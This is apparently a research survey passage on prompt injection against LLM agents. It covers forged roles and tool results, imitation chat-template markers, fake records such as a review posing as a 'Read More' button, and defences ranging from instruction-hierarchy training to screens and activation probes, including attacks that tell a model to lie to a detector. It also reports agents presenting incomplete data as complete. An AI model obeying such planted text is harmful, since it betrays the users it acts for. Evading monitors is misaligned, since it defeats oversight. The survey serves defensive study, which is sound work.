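Choi and colleagues added 108 related attacks to AgentDojo and ran them against an agent built on GPT-5.2, and 53 of them (49.1%) succeeded. These attacks forged items and fields inside a tool's output, such as an extra email with a false sender, rather than a complete call with its own result, so the rate doesn't show how often a forged call would succeed. Forging a call might work less often, because the model has to mistake part of one tool's output for a separate step in its own history, though it might work more often in tasks where the agent is about to make exactly that call.

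Testing with a fixed set of attacks may also understate what a persistent attacker can achieve. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that attacks agents to find their weaknesses and builds its own library of injection strategies from what succeeds and fails.

*TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models check that a tool result belongs to the task at hand. The researchers took genuine tool results from one task and delivered them, unchanged, to an agent working on another. In their example, an agent asked to cancel order 2941 receives the status of order 1837 and cancels that order instead. The main test covered eight models, three agent frameworks and seven kinds of task, including email, banking and file sharing. On average, 64.9% of trials ended with a wrong change to the simulated system.

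This success rate is for replaying real results, not forging them. To replay a result, an attacker would need control over the software that stores and delivers results, or a fault in that software. Zhi and colleagues cite one such fault, a vulnerability in one of MCP's software kits that could send a correct response to the wrong client. A replayed result also arrives in the proper place with the proper label, so the attack doesn't depend on the model misreading a boundary.

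The rate of wrong changes depended heavily on the model but little on the framework. DeepSeek V4 Pro made a wrong change in 96.7% of trials and Claude Opus 5 in only 1.9%. So a model can notice that a record doesn't fit its task, even when the record arrives through the normal channel. Yet Claude Opus 5 nearly always accepted the false record in Bronder's experiment, where nothing contradicted it. Both results are consistent with a model that detects visible mismatches but has little defence when there are none. The replayed results contained a mismatch because they came from another task, but an attacker who writes a record for the task at hand can avoid one by including the right order number or the exact price of the flight.

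## Why models accept forged roles and forged tool results

A forged tool result works only if the model misjudges where the text came from. Imitation markers made of ordinary characters fooled every model that Edelman and colleagues tested, although even a very small network could avoid this mistake by using special tokens to identify the true speaker.

They attribute this to training. In ordinary conversations, users' messages read like requests, tool outputs read like data, and text that looks like a message boundary usually is one. A model can therefore identify speakers from content (the style and meaning of a passage) or from structure (the markers and role labels around it) without checking whether the markers are genuine. They analysed an idealised two-layer model mathematically, and the table shows how each method performs in that model when a tool output contains text that imitates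 a user.

| How the model identifies the speaker | No attack | Imitated content only | Imitated markers only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Markers, real or imitation | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Special tokens only | Right | Right | Right | Right |

Ordinary training data covers only the "no attack" column, where all three methods give the right answer, so training doesn't favour the safe one.

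### Planted requests that pass for the user's

Role spoofing helps an attacker most when the model attributes planted text to the user, because an agent is supposed to carry out the user's requests. To measure this, Edelman and colleagues planted requests in tool results from AgentDojo's workspace tasks. The planted text imitated a conversation in which the agent finished its first task and the user then asked for the attacker's task.

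Agents refuse some of these tasks no matter who asks, so a failed injection doesn't necessarily show that the agent can tell a user from a web page. To account for this, the researchers also had the real user make each request, then divided the injection's success rate by the user's. For GPT-5.4, this gives 47.8 / 49.8, or about 96%. They tested each model on more than a hundred random pairs of user task and attacker task.

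| Model | Did the task when the request was planted | Did it when the user asked | Ratio | Planted request in a simpler test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.7% | 28.6% | 103.6% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.2% | 46.9% | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 49.8% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.7% | 66.6% | 92.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.2% | 65.5% | 65.9% | 98.8% |
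| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.0% | 34.8% | 63.1% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | – | – | 98.5% |

The ratio above 100% for Claude Opus 5 is within the margin of error, so it doesn't mean the model prefers attackers to users.

In the simpler test, the user's task and the attacker's came from the same pool of 24 everyday jobs, such as reading an email and adding a meeting to the calendar. Every job ended in a specific tool call, so the researchers could see whether the agent had followed the user or the attacker. The attack succeeded in more than 95% of attempts on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which isn't generally resistant, given its result in AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.8 was more resistant in AgentDojo than in the simpler test, perhaps because some of AgentDojo's attacker tasks look suspicious and the model examines them more closely when they arrive in a tool result.

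The AgentDojo set-up favoured the attacker because the planted text could contain any characters and the harness inserted it into the tool result unchanged. AgentDojo normally writes tool results in YAML and escapes them, adding characters that mark quotation marks and line breaks as content. Under these default settings, GPT-5.4 still carried out planted requests 86.6% as often as real ones, but the attack failed on Claude Opus 5. The researchers then switched the format to JSON, again escaping quotation marks and line breaks, and Claude Opus 5 carried out planted requests 83.6% as often as real ones (95% confidence interval 75.6% to 91.8%). Escaping alone therefore didn't protect this model, and a test in one output format doesn't reliably predict its behaviour in another.

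In all of these tests, the imitation markers reached the model as ordinary tokens, so the attacks didn't depend on the server faults that turn marker text into real special tokens.

### Who said what

The planted requests combined imitated content with imitated markers. To separate the two, Edelman and colleagues gave models a prepared conversation, quoted a few words from it, and asked whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They used two kinds of misleading conversation:

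- **Misleading content.** They took several consecutive messages from real agent conversations and put their contents into a single message with no markers between them. Part of a tool output might now read like a user's request.
- **Fake structure.** They filled every message with random web text, so that content gave no clue to the speaker, and added imitation markers.

Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake structure did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content than with fake structure. No model seemed to rely consistently on the special tokens.

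These leanings aren't fixed, since the results changed with the wording of the question, and Edelman and colleagues warn that a model may use different cues in different settings. They also tried several styles of imitation marker on each model and reported the most effective one, so the structure score is a worst case and the two scores are hard to compare directly.

### How training can move the weakness

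Developers train models to ignore prompt injections by showing them examples. Edelman and colleagues used a toy model to study how this training affects the cues a model relies on. In their artificial conversations, users, tools and an assistant each drew words from their own random distribution. The assistant's words depended on whether it was answering a user or a tool, so the model had to identify who had just spoken to predict them well.

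Training had three stages:

1. In pretraining, 90% of the documents had no markers at all, and the other 10% had markers made of ordinary tokens.
2. In instruction tuning, every conversation had real special tokens.
3. In adversarial training, half of the documents contained user or tool messages with the other speaker's kind of words, together with the correct replies.

After the second stage, misleading content worked against the model but fake markers did not. After the third, the reverse was true. An attack that combined the two worked at both points, with only a small decline in effectiveness. The model's attention patterns show which earlier tokens most affect a prediction. These patterns shifted accordingly, from nearby content to the latest role label that seemed to open a message, whether the marker before it was real or fake.

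The mathematics of the two-layer model shows why this can happen. Each token x carries a content clue,

ℓ(x) = log(p_user(x) / p_tool(x)),

which is positive if users produce the token more often than tools do. In simplified form, the model's decision about the speaker depends on

z = (1 − w)C + w·r,

where C is an average of the content clues, r is +1 or −1 according to the role label the model reads, and w is the weight on structure. A positive z means "user". To choose which label to read, the model scores how strongly each one seems to follow a message marker:

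s_real + η·s_fake.

Pretraining made ordinary-token markers useful, but the safe setting is η = 0, which ignores fake markers. The second and third stages contain no fake markers, so s_fake is always zero and η does not affect any prediction. Adversarial training can correct the content errors by raising w, but nothing in the data pushes η towards zero.

Edelman and colleagues don't prove that training finds these particular weights, and a two-layer network is much simpler than a commercial model. But they saw a similar lack of transfer when they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B against one kind of cue. If commercial training works the same way, a model that has become much better at ignoring suspicious-sounding text may still accept a well-formatted imitation.

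### Style or markers

Researchers disagree about which cue matters most. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that style does. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognise which role tag surrounded a passage. The training texts were identical for every role, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. When the researchers relabelled real users' messages as tool output in four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probes still assigned the messages a 76–88% probability of coming from a user and at most 20% of coming from a tool. Ye and colleagues call this mismatch between the tag and the role the probes detect "role confusion".

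They also showed that style affects behaviour. Six models received harmful requests along with fabricated reasoning that imitated their own style. The attack succeeded in 61% of cases, but in only 10% when another model had reworded the same argument in a different style. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% and 63%). In a further 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, success rose from 2% for the planted instructions that the probes linked least to the user to 70% for those they linked most. Some of the planted texts stated that the instruction came from the user.

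In the study of tokenizer settings described earlier, Zhan and colleagues found that an attack's success can depend heavily on whether its imitation markers reach the model as real special tokens or as ordinary ones. This should make little difference if style determines whether a model accepts a forged role. The researchers kept every character of the attack the same and changed only how the server encoded the markers. They also equalised the number of tokens, in case a longer input affected the result. The table shows how often each model called the attacker's tool in 400 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an agent reads a poisoned tool result.

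| Model | Markers as special tokens | Same markers as ordinary tokens | Role labels in plain words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% |

Across these cases and a second set about stealing data, ordinary encoding cut the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of the four models. Zhan and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat a special token as the start of a new turn because, in training, it appears only where a new turn really starts.

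Qwen3-8B was the exception, with a drop of only 8 points. It seems to detect the imitation turn by reasoning about the text, since the drop grew to 50 points when the researchers suppressed its reasoning. An earlier experiment by other researchers had found no effect of encoding on this model. Zhan and colleagues traced that result to the measure, a probability already so close to 100% that it had little room to change.

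When Ye and colleagues put style and tags in conflict, style outweighed the tags. Zhan and colleagues held style constant and found that the markers' encoding mattered a great deal. Both findings can be true if models combine the cues, as "Who said what" suggests.

It is harder to explain why ordinary-token markers worked well against the newer models tested by Edelman and colleagues but badly against three of these older ones. The models and attack texts differed, and the wording of the attack may account for much of the gap. Zhan and colleagues searched more than a hundred spellings for each of the four models, and the best spelling for each came within about 12 points of the attack with real special tokens.

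*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) provides evidence that role markers matter, but it doesn't show whether the effect comes from their text or their encoding. Wrapping injected instructions in an imitation of each model's chat template raised average attack success across six open models from 5.2% to 32.1% on three of AgentDojo's environments, and from 15.1% to 45.9% on InjecAgent. The effect varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, success against GLM-4.5 rose from 0% to 57.3%, while success against Grok-2, whose template has weak role markers, rose only from 16.5% to 17.7%.

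The imitation didn't have to be exact. When Chang and colleagues altered a tenth of the template's characters at random, the attack still worked better than plain orders on all three models they tried. But a poorly matched template could work worse than no template. On InjecAgent, Llama 4 followed plain orders about 50% of the time, but orders in other models' templates only 14% to 41% of the time.

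### Following a tool result without mistaking its source

A model may also follow text in a tool result even when the text is correctly labeled as such. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models conflicting instructions from different sources, with honest labels and no forged markers, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies. When gpt-oss-120b followed either the user's instruction or a conflicting one in a tool result, it followed the user's only 69% of the time.

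Position strongly affected which instruction the models followed. They followed the first of two conflicting lines 72–95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23–63% of the time when they were in separate messages. With separate messages, the Qwen 3 models usually followed the later one, whereas the two gpt-oss models mostly followed the developer's, as OpenAI had trained them to do. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, an operator's policy at the start of the conversation was less effective for every model in the real system message than as labelled text in a user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 points, though some of it may be because the real system message also placed the policy next to the tool definitions.

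An imitation user message near the end of a tool result can therefore succeed because of its position as well as its apparent source, so success rates from *ChatInject* and similar studies are weak evidence of role confusion on their own. The comparison by Edelman and colleagues is stronger evidence because their real user also made the request late in the conversation. Ye and colleagues used probes to measure attribution more directly, but the link they found between confusion and success is partly a correlation because the planted texts also differed in other ways.

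Claims about what a model recognised need particular care. The first version of the paper now called *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reported that models detected fabricated authority in 98.7% of trials and went ahead in 99.3%. The revised version withdraws that interpretation because the software that flagged "detection" had mostly matched negated phrases.

### Imitation records inside a tool result

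Inside a tool result, a model has only delimiters to separate one email or comment from the next.

Choi and colleagues found an example in agents that browse the web. These agents receive a simplified list of a page's contents in which each button has a number. An attacker can write a product review that imitates an entry for a "Read More" button and give it the number of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent that tries to read the rest of the reviews then buys the product. The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser.

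To measure the underlying confusion, the researchers prepared 157 test cases. Of these, 112 used JSON data, such as emails and calendar entries, and 45 used web pages. Six models from 2025 answered simple questions about the data, such as who wrote the first comment or which number belonged to a button. An attack succeeded if the model returned data the attacker had planted.

| Model | Attack success on JSON | Attack success on web pages |
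| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Without an attack, the models could read the data well enough to answer 81–85% of the JSON questions and 98–100% of the web-page questions correctly. The JSON percentages appear to come from 67 attacks per model, so the differences between models in the JSON column could be due to chance.

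In the JSON cases, the attacker's quotation marks were escaped, so a parser, which applies the format's rules exactly, would have treated the whole attack as the body of one email or comment. A model instead infers where one record ends and another begins from the overall pattern, based on what it has learned records tend to look like, so an almost correct delimiter still contributes. When Choi and colleagues tried five kinds of inexact delimiter on GPT-5.2, including some that barely resembled the real ones, the attack succeeded in 36–43% of JSON cases.

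Using the exact delimiters still helped on web pages, where the software doesn't escape anything and the attacker can type the real ones. Attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 100% of the time with the real delimiters and 20–53% of the time with altered ones.

A full imitation record in JSON succeeded in 31–43% of attempts, depending on the model, while a few loose fields that didn't form a valid record succeeded in 12–20%. This is probably again because the model responds to the whole pattern. Every field in a complete record suggests that a new item has begun, whereas a sender's name on its own in the middle of an email looks like part of the email.

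### After the first mistake

An experiment on older agents suggests that an agent that has misread a record often won't correct itself later, though in principle it can. In *Breaking ReAct Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) studied agents that, like the bookstore chatbot, write down a "thought" before each tool call. They planted 510 harmful orders from InjecAgent in tool results. In some runs they included a harmless request, such as a simple sum, alongside the order. They named this the foot-in-the-door attack, after the finding in psychology that people who agree to a small favour are more likely to agree to a large one. In other runs they wrote the agent's next thought themselves, stating an intention to carry out the order.

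| Attack | Mixtral | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful order alone | 30.3% | 70.5% | 57.5% | 9.3% | 41.9% |
| With a harmless request | 66.2% | 91.6% | 93.8% | 54.1% | 76.4% |
| With an inserted thought | 98.3% | 77.6% | 79.7% | 95.4% | 87.8% |
| With both | 99.2% | 97.0% | 96.7% | 95.4% | 97.1% |

GPT-4o mini followed fewer than one in ten of the plain orders, but almost all of them once its thought named the action. Nakash and colleagues conclude that these agents judge whether an action is safe mainly while writing the thought, and seldom reconsider afterwards. Even adding a harmless request for a calculator the agent didn't have raised the average attack success rate to 56.9%. Requests for other missing tools were less effective, and on the two Llama models the average success rate across eight such tools was slightly below the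 rate for the order alone.

An outside attacker can't write an agent's thoughts directly, so the inserted-thought results show what happens after an agent has accepted something false. If the same tendency persists in current coding agents, Claude Code's written conclusion that the pull request looked good made it less likely to go back for the real code. But some newer models check their earlier steps, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in the airline test.

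### From forged users to forged tool results

Impersonating a user and forging a tool call both require the model to process text as if it contained a message boundary that isn't there. Given the evidence about impersonation, it is unsurprising that forged calls sometimes work, but the success rates for impersonation don't carry over to them.

First, forging a tool result gains the attacker something different from forging a user request. A planted request that passes for the user's carries the authority to give orders, and the role-spoofing tests count how often the agent obeys. A forged result gives no orders, but it may lead the agent to skip a tool call, and none of those tests counted skipped calls.

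Second, a forged tool result looks like text that belongs in a tool result, whereas a user's request looks out of place there. Models also tend to accept a result's description of itself. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* found that whether agents invented a value depended largely on whether the response signalled a failure. The fake call does look out of place, because the agent is supposed to have written it, but the experiments with fabricated reasoning suggest that models can also mistake inserted text for their own.

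Three of the studies imitated parts of a tool record, though always together with an order:

- The planted text that Edelman and colleagues used in AgentDojo ended with an imitation tool call and output, and most models followed the request before it nearly as often as a real one.
- *ChatInject* added an imitation of the model's tool-calling format, which raised success in nine of ten comparisons. It repeated the attacker's order and included no tool result.
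- Zhan and colleagues built an attack using only the markers for tool calls and tool output. Encoding these as special tokens added 9 to 20 points to its success, compared with the same text in ordinary tokens.

The delimiter tests by Choi and colleagues are closer to a forged tool result in one respect, because they contained no instructions. But they forged records and fields within a single tool's output, where no special tokens mark the boundaries. Special tokens do separate one call from the next, so a forged call should be easier for a model to reject, although the pull-request attack shows that a model can still accept one.

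## Training models and screening text as defences

Developers can train a model to resist planted text, or use separate software to screen the text and the agent's actions. Training has made current models hard to hijack with planted orders, but neither approach has done nearly as much against text that misinforms the agent without giving an order.

### Ranking instructions by source

The main training method teaches a model an instruction hierarchy, which is a ranking of speakers like the one in OpenAI's Harmony format. Eric Wallace and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024, and Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Working down from the system message to the developer, the user and finally the tools, let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy speaker i's instructions. Then

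Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if this leaves at least one response,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise.

The model therefore follows a lower-ranking instruction only when it is compatible with every higher-ranking one. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for the PIN, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's request.

A forged tool result contains no instruction, so it doesn't change which responses are allowed. In the pull-request attack, the rule allows the agent either to fetch the code or to skip the fetch. The agent chooses based on what it thinks has already happened, which the ranking of instructions doesn't cover.

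The rule also permits planted instructions that don't conflict with the user's request, such as the replacement notices that GPT-5 usually followed. If a model attributes planted text to the user, it will give that text the user's priority even when it applies the ranking correctly.

The training in *IH-Challenge* works as follows:

1. The researchers prepare a task with a high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message, and a short program that checks whether a response obeys the high-ranking instruction.
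2. An attacking model fills the slot with a conflicting instruction, tries it on the model in training, and revises it according to the result.
3. The model in training answers the finished prompt several times, and reinforcement learning strengthens the answers that pass the check.

Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, so a model that refuses everything scores badly.

This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model also resisted fake system messages better, although the training hadn't included that attack. The training slightly lowered the model's win rate in chat comparisons with OpenAI's older o1, from 71% to 66%.

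Every conflict in this training is between instructions, so the model gets no practice at telling whether a tool really ran. The usual tests have the same gap. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that IHEval, an earlier test that does include tool outputs, gives the model prepared tool calls and results rather than letting it choose its own calls. A test with prepared calls can't show whether a model would skip one.

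### What the system cards measure

Developers report how well their models resist prompt injection in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* summarises the results OpenAI added to its GPT-5.6 card in August 2026. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reviewed Anthropic's 319-page card for Claude Fable 5 from June.

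| Model | What the test covered | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | A user's attempts to override higher-ranking instructions, written by an attacking model | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Orders hidden in material that tools supply | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Same | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Same | 2.94% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding tasks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
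| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same | 2.09% |

The OpenAI figures are shares of attempts in its own test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use. An attacker can also try more than once. If attempts were independent, 20 attempts at a 3.77% success rate would give

1 − (1 − 0.0377)²⁰ ≈ 54%

as the chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, because similar texts tend to fail for the same reason, but a low rate per attempt can still leave a persistent attacker with good odds.

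The OpenAI and Anthropic rates aren't comparable with each other because the attacks and tasks differ. The choice of attack matters a lot. Claude Opus 4.8 has a rate of 2.09% in the table, but it carried out every planted request in the simpler role-spoofing test by Edelman and colleagues, where the attacker's tasks were ordinary office jobs.

Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate so far on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company. Both developers have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra in September and the two announced in November in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

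A review of the system card for the release in between, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, says that resistance to indirect prompt injection had improved, but that Mythos 5.1 was relatively prone to accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation. Such a claim is a false statement about what has already happened, much like the forged payment in the airline example, and a test of planted orders wouldn't measure whether a model accepts it.

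### Orders and false data against the same agent

The gap between planted orders and planted data is clearest in the AgentDojo experiment by Choi and colleagues, in which an agent built on GPT-5.2 fell for 0.2% of the orders and 49.1% of the data injections. They used 96 of the benchmark's user tasks and switched tool results from YAML to JSON, which they consider more common in real tools. For planted orders, they used the benchmark's existing attacks, which had grown from 629 to 935. They wrote 108 data injections: 55 for the office workspace, 28 for travel, 16 for Slack and 9 for banking.

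The agent had no added defence, but OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.2 to resist injection. The researchers credit that training for the orders' low success rate.

The data injections corrupt many kinds of trusted field, for example by adding a transaction to a bank history so that the agent calculates the wrong total. They don't test forged tool results separately.

The gap between the two rates probably overstates the difference between orders and data. AgentDojo's planted orders have been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train against them or similar ones, whereas the data injections were new. A forged transaction also only has to distort an answer the user already wants, while a planted order usually has to make the agent start an unrelated task. Even so, a model can resist nearly every planted order and remain vulnerable to planted data.

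### Why two screens missed the data injections

Choi and colleagues added existing defences to this agent, including two screens that look for signs of an attack. (Other defences, which restrict what the agent can do with untrusted data, did better.)

| Added screen | What it inspects | Data injections that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Text before the model reads it | 50.0% |
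| AlignmentCheck | The agent's actions, in the light of the whole context | 45.4% |

Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a classifier from Meta that looks for text typical of injected instructions. It detected 326 of the 935 planted instructions (34.9%) and none of the 108 data injections. The rise from 49.1% to 50.0% is only one attack, so it doesn't suggest that the screen made things worse. The classifier missed the data injections because they don't tell the agent to do anything. A forged email, for example, has the same sender, subject and body fields as the real emails around it.

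Choi and colleagues suggest training such classifiers to recognise fake tool outputs and false metadata. This might help, but harmless text can contain the same patterns. People forward emails with the original headers, and developers paste tool output into bug reports. Pasted and forged records would be hard for a classifier to tell apart from the text alone, and blocking both would make the agent less useful.

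**AlignmentCheck** uses a language model to judge whether the agent's actions fit the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a human reviewer. It correctly identified the planted data as the problem in only one of those 14. It gave unrelated reasons for the other 13, which could lead the reviewer to look in the wrong place and approve the action.

This screen fails because a data injection leaves the user's task in place, so a merge after a fake review looks like what the user wanted. The screen would have to check whether the review was real, and Choi and colleagues propose training or prompting it to check how the agent has interpreted its data. But the screen gets the same forged text as the agent, so if the forgery is consistent, the screen may also treat it as real unless it has the harness's log as well.

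### Training a model to recognise the speaker

Developers could also train the model to identify the source of a passage, which is the skill it lacks. Edelman and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. When they asked it whether a quoted passage came from a tool, it had got every attacked case wrong. They fine-tuned one copy on misleading content without markers and another on fake markers, then tested both on attacks, tasks and question wordings that weren't in the training data.

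| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on fake markers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 100% correct | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitation of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other fake markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Each copy fully resisted new attacks of the kind it had trained on, but the training barely transferred to the other kind. The copy trained on misleading content still accepted every imitation of Qwen's own format, the one an attacker would be most likely to choose.

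However, the copy trained on fake markers resisted seven new attack formats, including the imitation of Qwen's own format, after seeing only four in training. So a model can learn more from such examples than a list of forbidden strings. Edelman and colleagues don't report a copy trained on both kinds of attack together, which is presumably what a developer would do. Their experiment shows that narrow training leaves gaps, but not how well broad training would work.

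They also trained and tested the copies on a question about who sent a message. An agent that answers this question correctly might still act on the planted text, so a developer would also need to measure its tool calls.

### Asking the model who spoke

A harness can always identify the true source of each message. If it could also detect which source the model attributes each message to, it could flag any mismatch.

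Edelman and colleagues tested who a model thought had sent an earlier message by quoting part of it and asking whether the user had sent it. They ran 1,000 conversations in each condition on Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. Both models attributed part of the tool output to someone else in every attacked conversation and in none of the clean ones, so the method initially seemed to separate the two perfectly.

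Asking the model where a passage came from failed against an attacker who expected the question. When researchers added an instruction to the planted text to attribute every message to a tool, the detection rate fell from 100% to 0% for Gemma and 25% for Qwen. The attacker can influence the model's answer in the same way as the agent's other output, because both are generated text. Questioning the model about every passage would also require a lot of extra computation.

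### Reading the speaker from the model's activations

Linear probes, like those Ye and colleagues used to study role confusion, avoid the need to ask because they read the model's internal activations. Edelman and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a token came from a tool. If p(t) is the probe's score for token t *not* coming from a tool, the detector flags a tool message when

max p(t) > τ,

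where the maximum is over all the tokens in the message and τ is a threshold. An attacker can't hide a forged passage by surrounding it with harmless text, as they could if the detector used the average score.

The best training data was conversations in which every message was random tokens between genuine special tokens. Random text has no style, so the probe can learn only from how the model represents the real structure. The training data contained no attacks. Ye and colleagues had trained their probes on single messages and left open whether such probes could detect attacks.

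The new probes detected more than 99% of successful role-spoofing attacks on both Gemma and Qwen, with no false positives. The tests used 2,156 clean examples from AgentDojo, from the researchers' own test environment and from a separate collection of agent conversations. They also used 3,909 attacked examples for Gemma and 6,743 for Qwen, all with injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs.

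The probes also detected every attack that told the model to lie about the speaker. They did better than probes trained directly on examples of injections and the best of more than 100 versions of Ye-style probes that Edelman and colleagues tried. The comparison covered false-positive rates from 0% to 1%, the range that matters for a detector that runs on every tool result.

Even rates at the low end of that range can cause trouble in long tasks. In the test with 1,000 conversations, the researchers set the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. For an agent that makes 300 tool calls, and assuming independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

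1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

If every alarm stopped the agent, about a quarter of such tasks would end early. The harness could instead fetch the flagged result again or ask the user, but someone would still have to decide what to do if the alarm went off again.

Running the probe also requires access to the model's activations, so an operator who rents a model through an online service depends on the provider to run it. The researchers tested two open models and did not report trying attacks tuned to evade the probes. Probes are also in use on at least one commercial model. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic uses them to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

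The probes detect only role spoofing, which limits what they can do about false beliefs about tools:

- **A forged call and result.** In an example that Edelman and colleagues show, the probe responds to the imitation user and assistant passages but not to the imitation tool passages. The fake call might therefore trigger an alarm, because the agent is supposed to have written it, while the fake result probably wouldn't.
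- **A forged record inside a real result.** An extra email with a false sender looks like tool output and is in a tool message, so the model has the right speaker in mind and there is no mismatch to detect.
- **A plain claim that a tool is broken.** The model may know exactly where the claim came from and still believe it.

### Passing on only the data a task needs

Another kind of screen tries to remove the attack without recognising it. An agent that needs one email address may receive a whole contact record, and an attacker can hide instructions anywhere in it. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) proposes giving the agent only the address.

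Before the agent calls a tool, a language model writes down what data the tool should return, its format, and any limits on its values. For example, an age might have to be a number from 0 to 120. After the call, the language model extracts the data that fits this description, and the agent never sees the rest.

This doesn't work when the agent needs a long passage, such as the body of an email to summarise. Yu and colleagues therefore added a second check, which gives the text to a language model and detects whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, another step removes the words that prompted the call.

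They tested three open models on AgentDojo. The attack in the table puts an injected instruction under a heading that labels it an important message. The attack success rates are consistent with 949 attempts per model, and the task figures cover 97 user tasks run without an attack.

| Model | Tasks completed, before and after adding both steps | Attack success, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
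| gpt-oss-120b | 61.86% → 48.45% | 26.45% → 0.53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.48% → 28.87% | 22.23% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.51% → 45.36% | 29.82% → 0.11% |

The attacks almost disappeared, but so did a lot of useful work. Qwen3 lost nearly half of the tasks it could previously complete. Yu and colleagues found that its longer reasoning made the second check worse, because it more often mistook normal data for a trigger and removed it. With parsing alone, Qwen3 completed 63.92% of tasks. Attack success was then about 1% on average over three kinds of planted order, compared with about 14% without a defence. (The published averages are lower because they include runs without an attack.)

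A forged value would often pass both checks. Yu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to send a payment to a doctor. The agent looks up the doctor's email address and finds planted text with the attacker's address instead. The parser passes this address on because it has the right format and matches what the agent requested. The second check doesn't catch it either, because the text doesn't prompt an unauthorised tool call. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and AgentDojo's standard attacks don't test it.

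The same reasoning applies to false information about tools, although Yu and colleagues didn't test any. Suppose an agent expects a list of prices and the web page also claims that the payment tool is offline. The parser would probably drop the claim as irrelevant. But if the agent expects a test result, a forged "passed" fits the description as well as a genuine one. The parser might also drop a genuine warning that the data is incomplete, and the agents Kaynar and colleagues tested already tended to report incomplete data as complete.

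In the pull-request attack, the agent calls a tool to get the description, so a strict parser might discard the fake code that follows it. But the parser is also a language model, so it could misjudge where the description ends, as the agent does, or keep the code because it looks useful for the review.

### Whether more training would solve the problem

Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may overcome role spoofing entirely if developers add these attacks to the training data. This view has reasonable support. GPT-5.2 rarely follows AgentDojo's planted orders, GPT-5-Mini learned to resist attacks it hadn't seen in training, and one copy of Qwen3.5-27B generalised from four fake formats to seven others. Low success rates on planted orders aren't enough to establish that training can eliminate role spoofing, but they show that it can change how models treat untrusted text.

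The same researchers call this approach brittle because a model may learn to handle the added cases without learning a reliable way to identify the speaker. The 0% result on Qwen's own markers supports their view. A developer can add fake markers to the training set after someone discovers the problem, but a new attack may rely on a cue the set doesn't cover. Training on all but one kind of attack and testing on the one left out would give an early indication of how serious this weakness is.

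Some attacks contain clearer signs than others that a model could be trained to detect. A forged tool call lacks genuine special tokens, which the model could learn to check for. The model can recognise a forged record inside a tool result only by applying the format's rules. A plain claim that search is offline contains no reliable sign of an attack.

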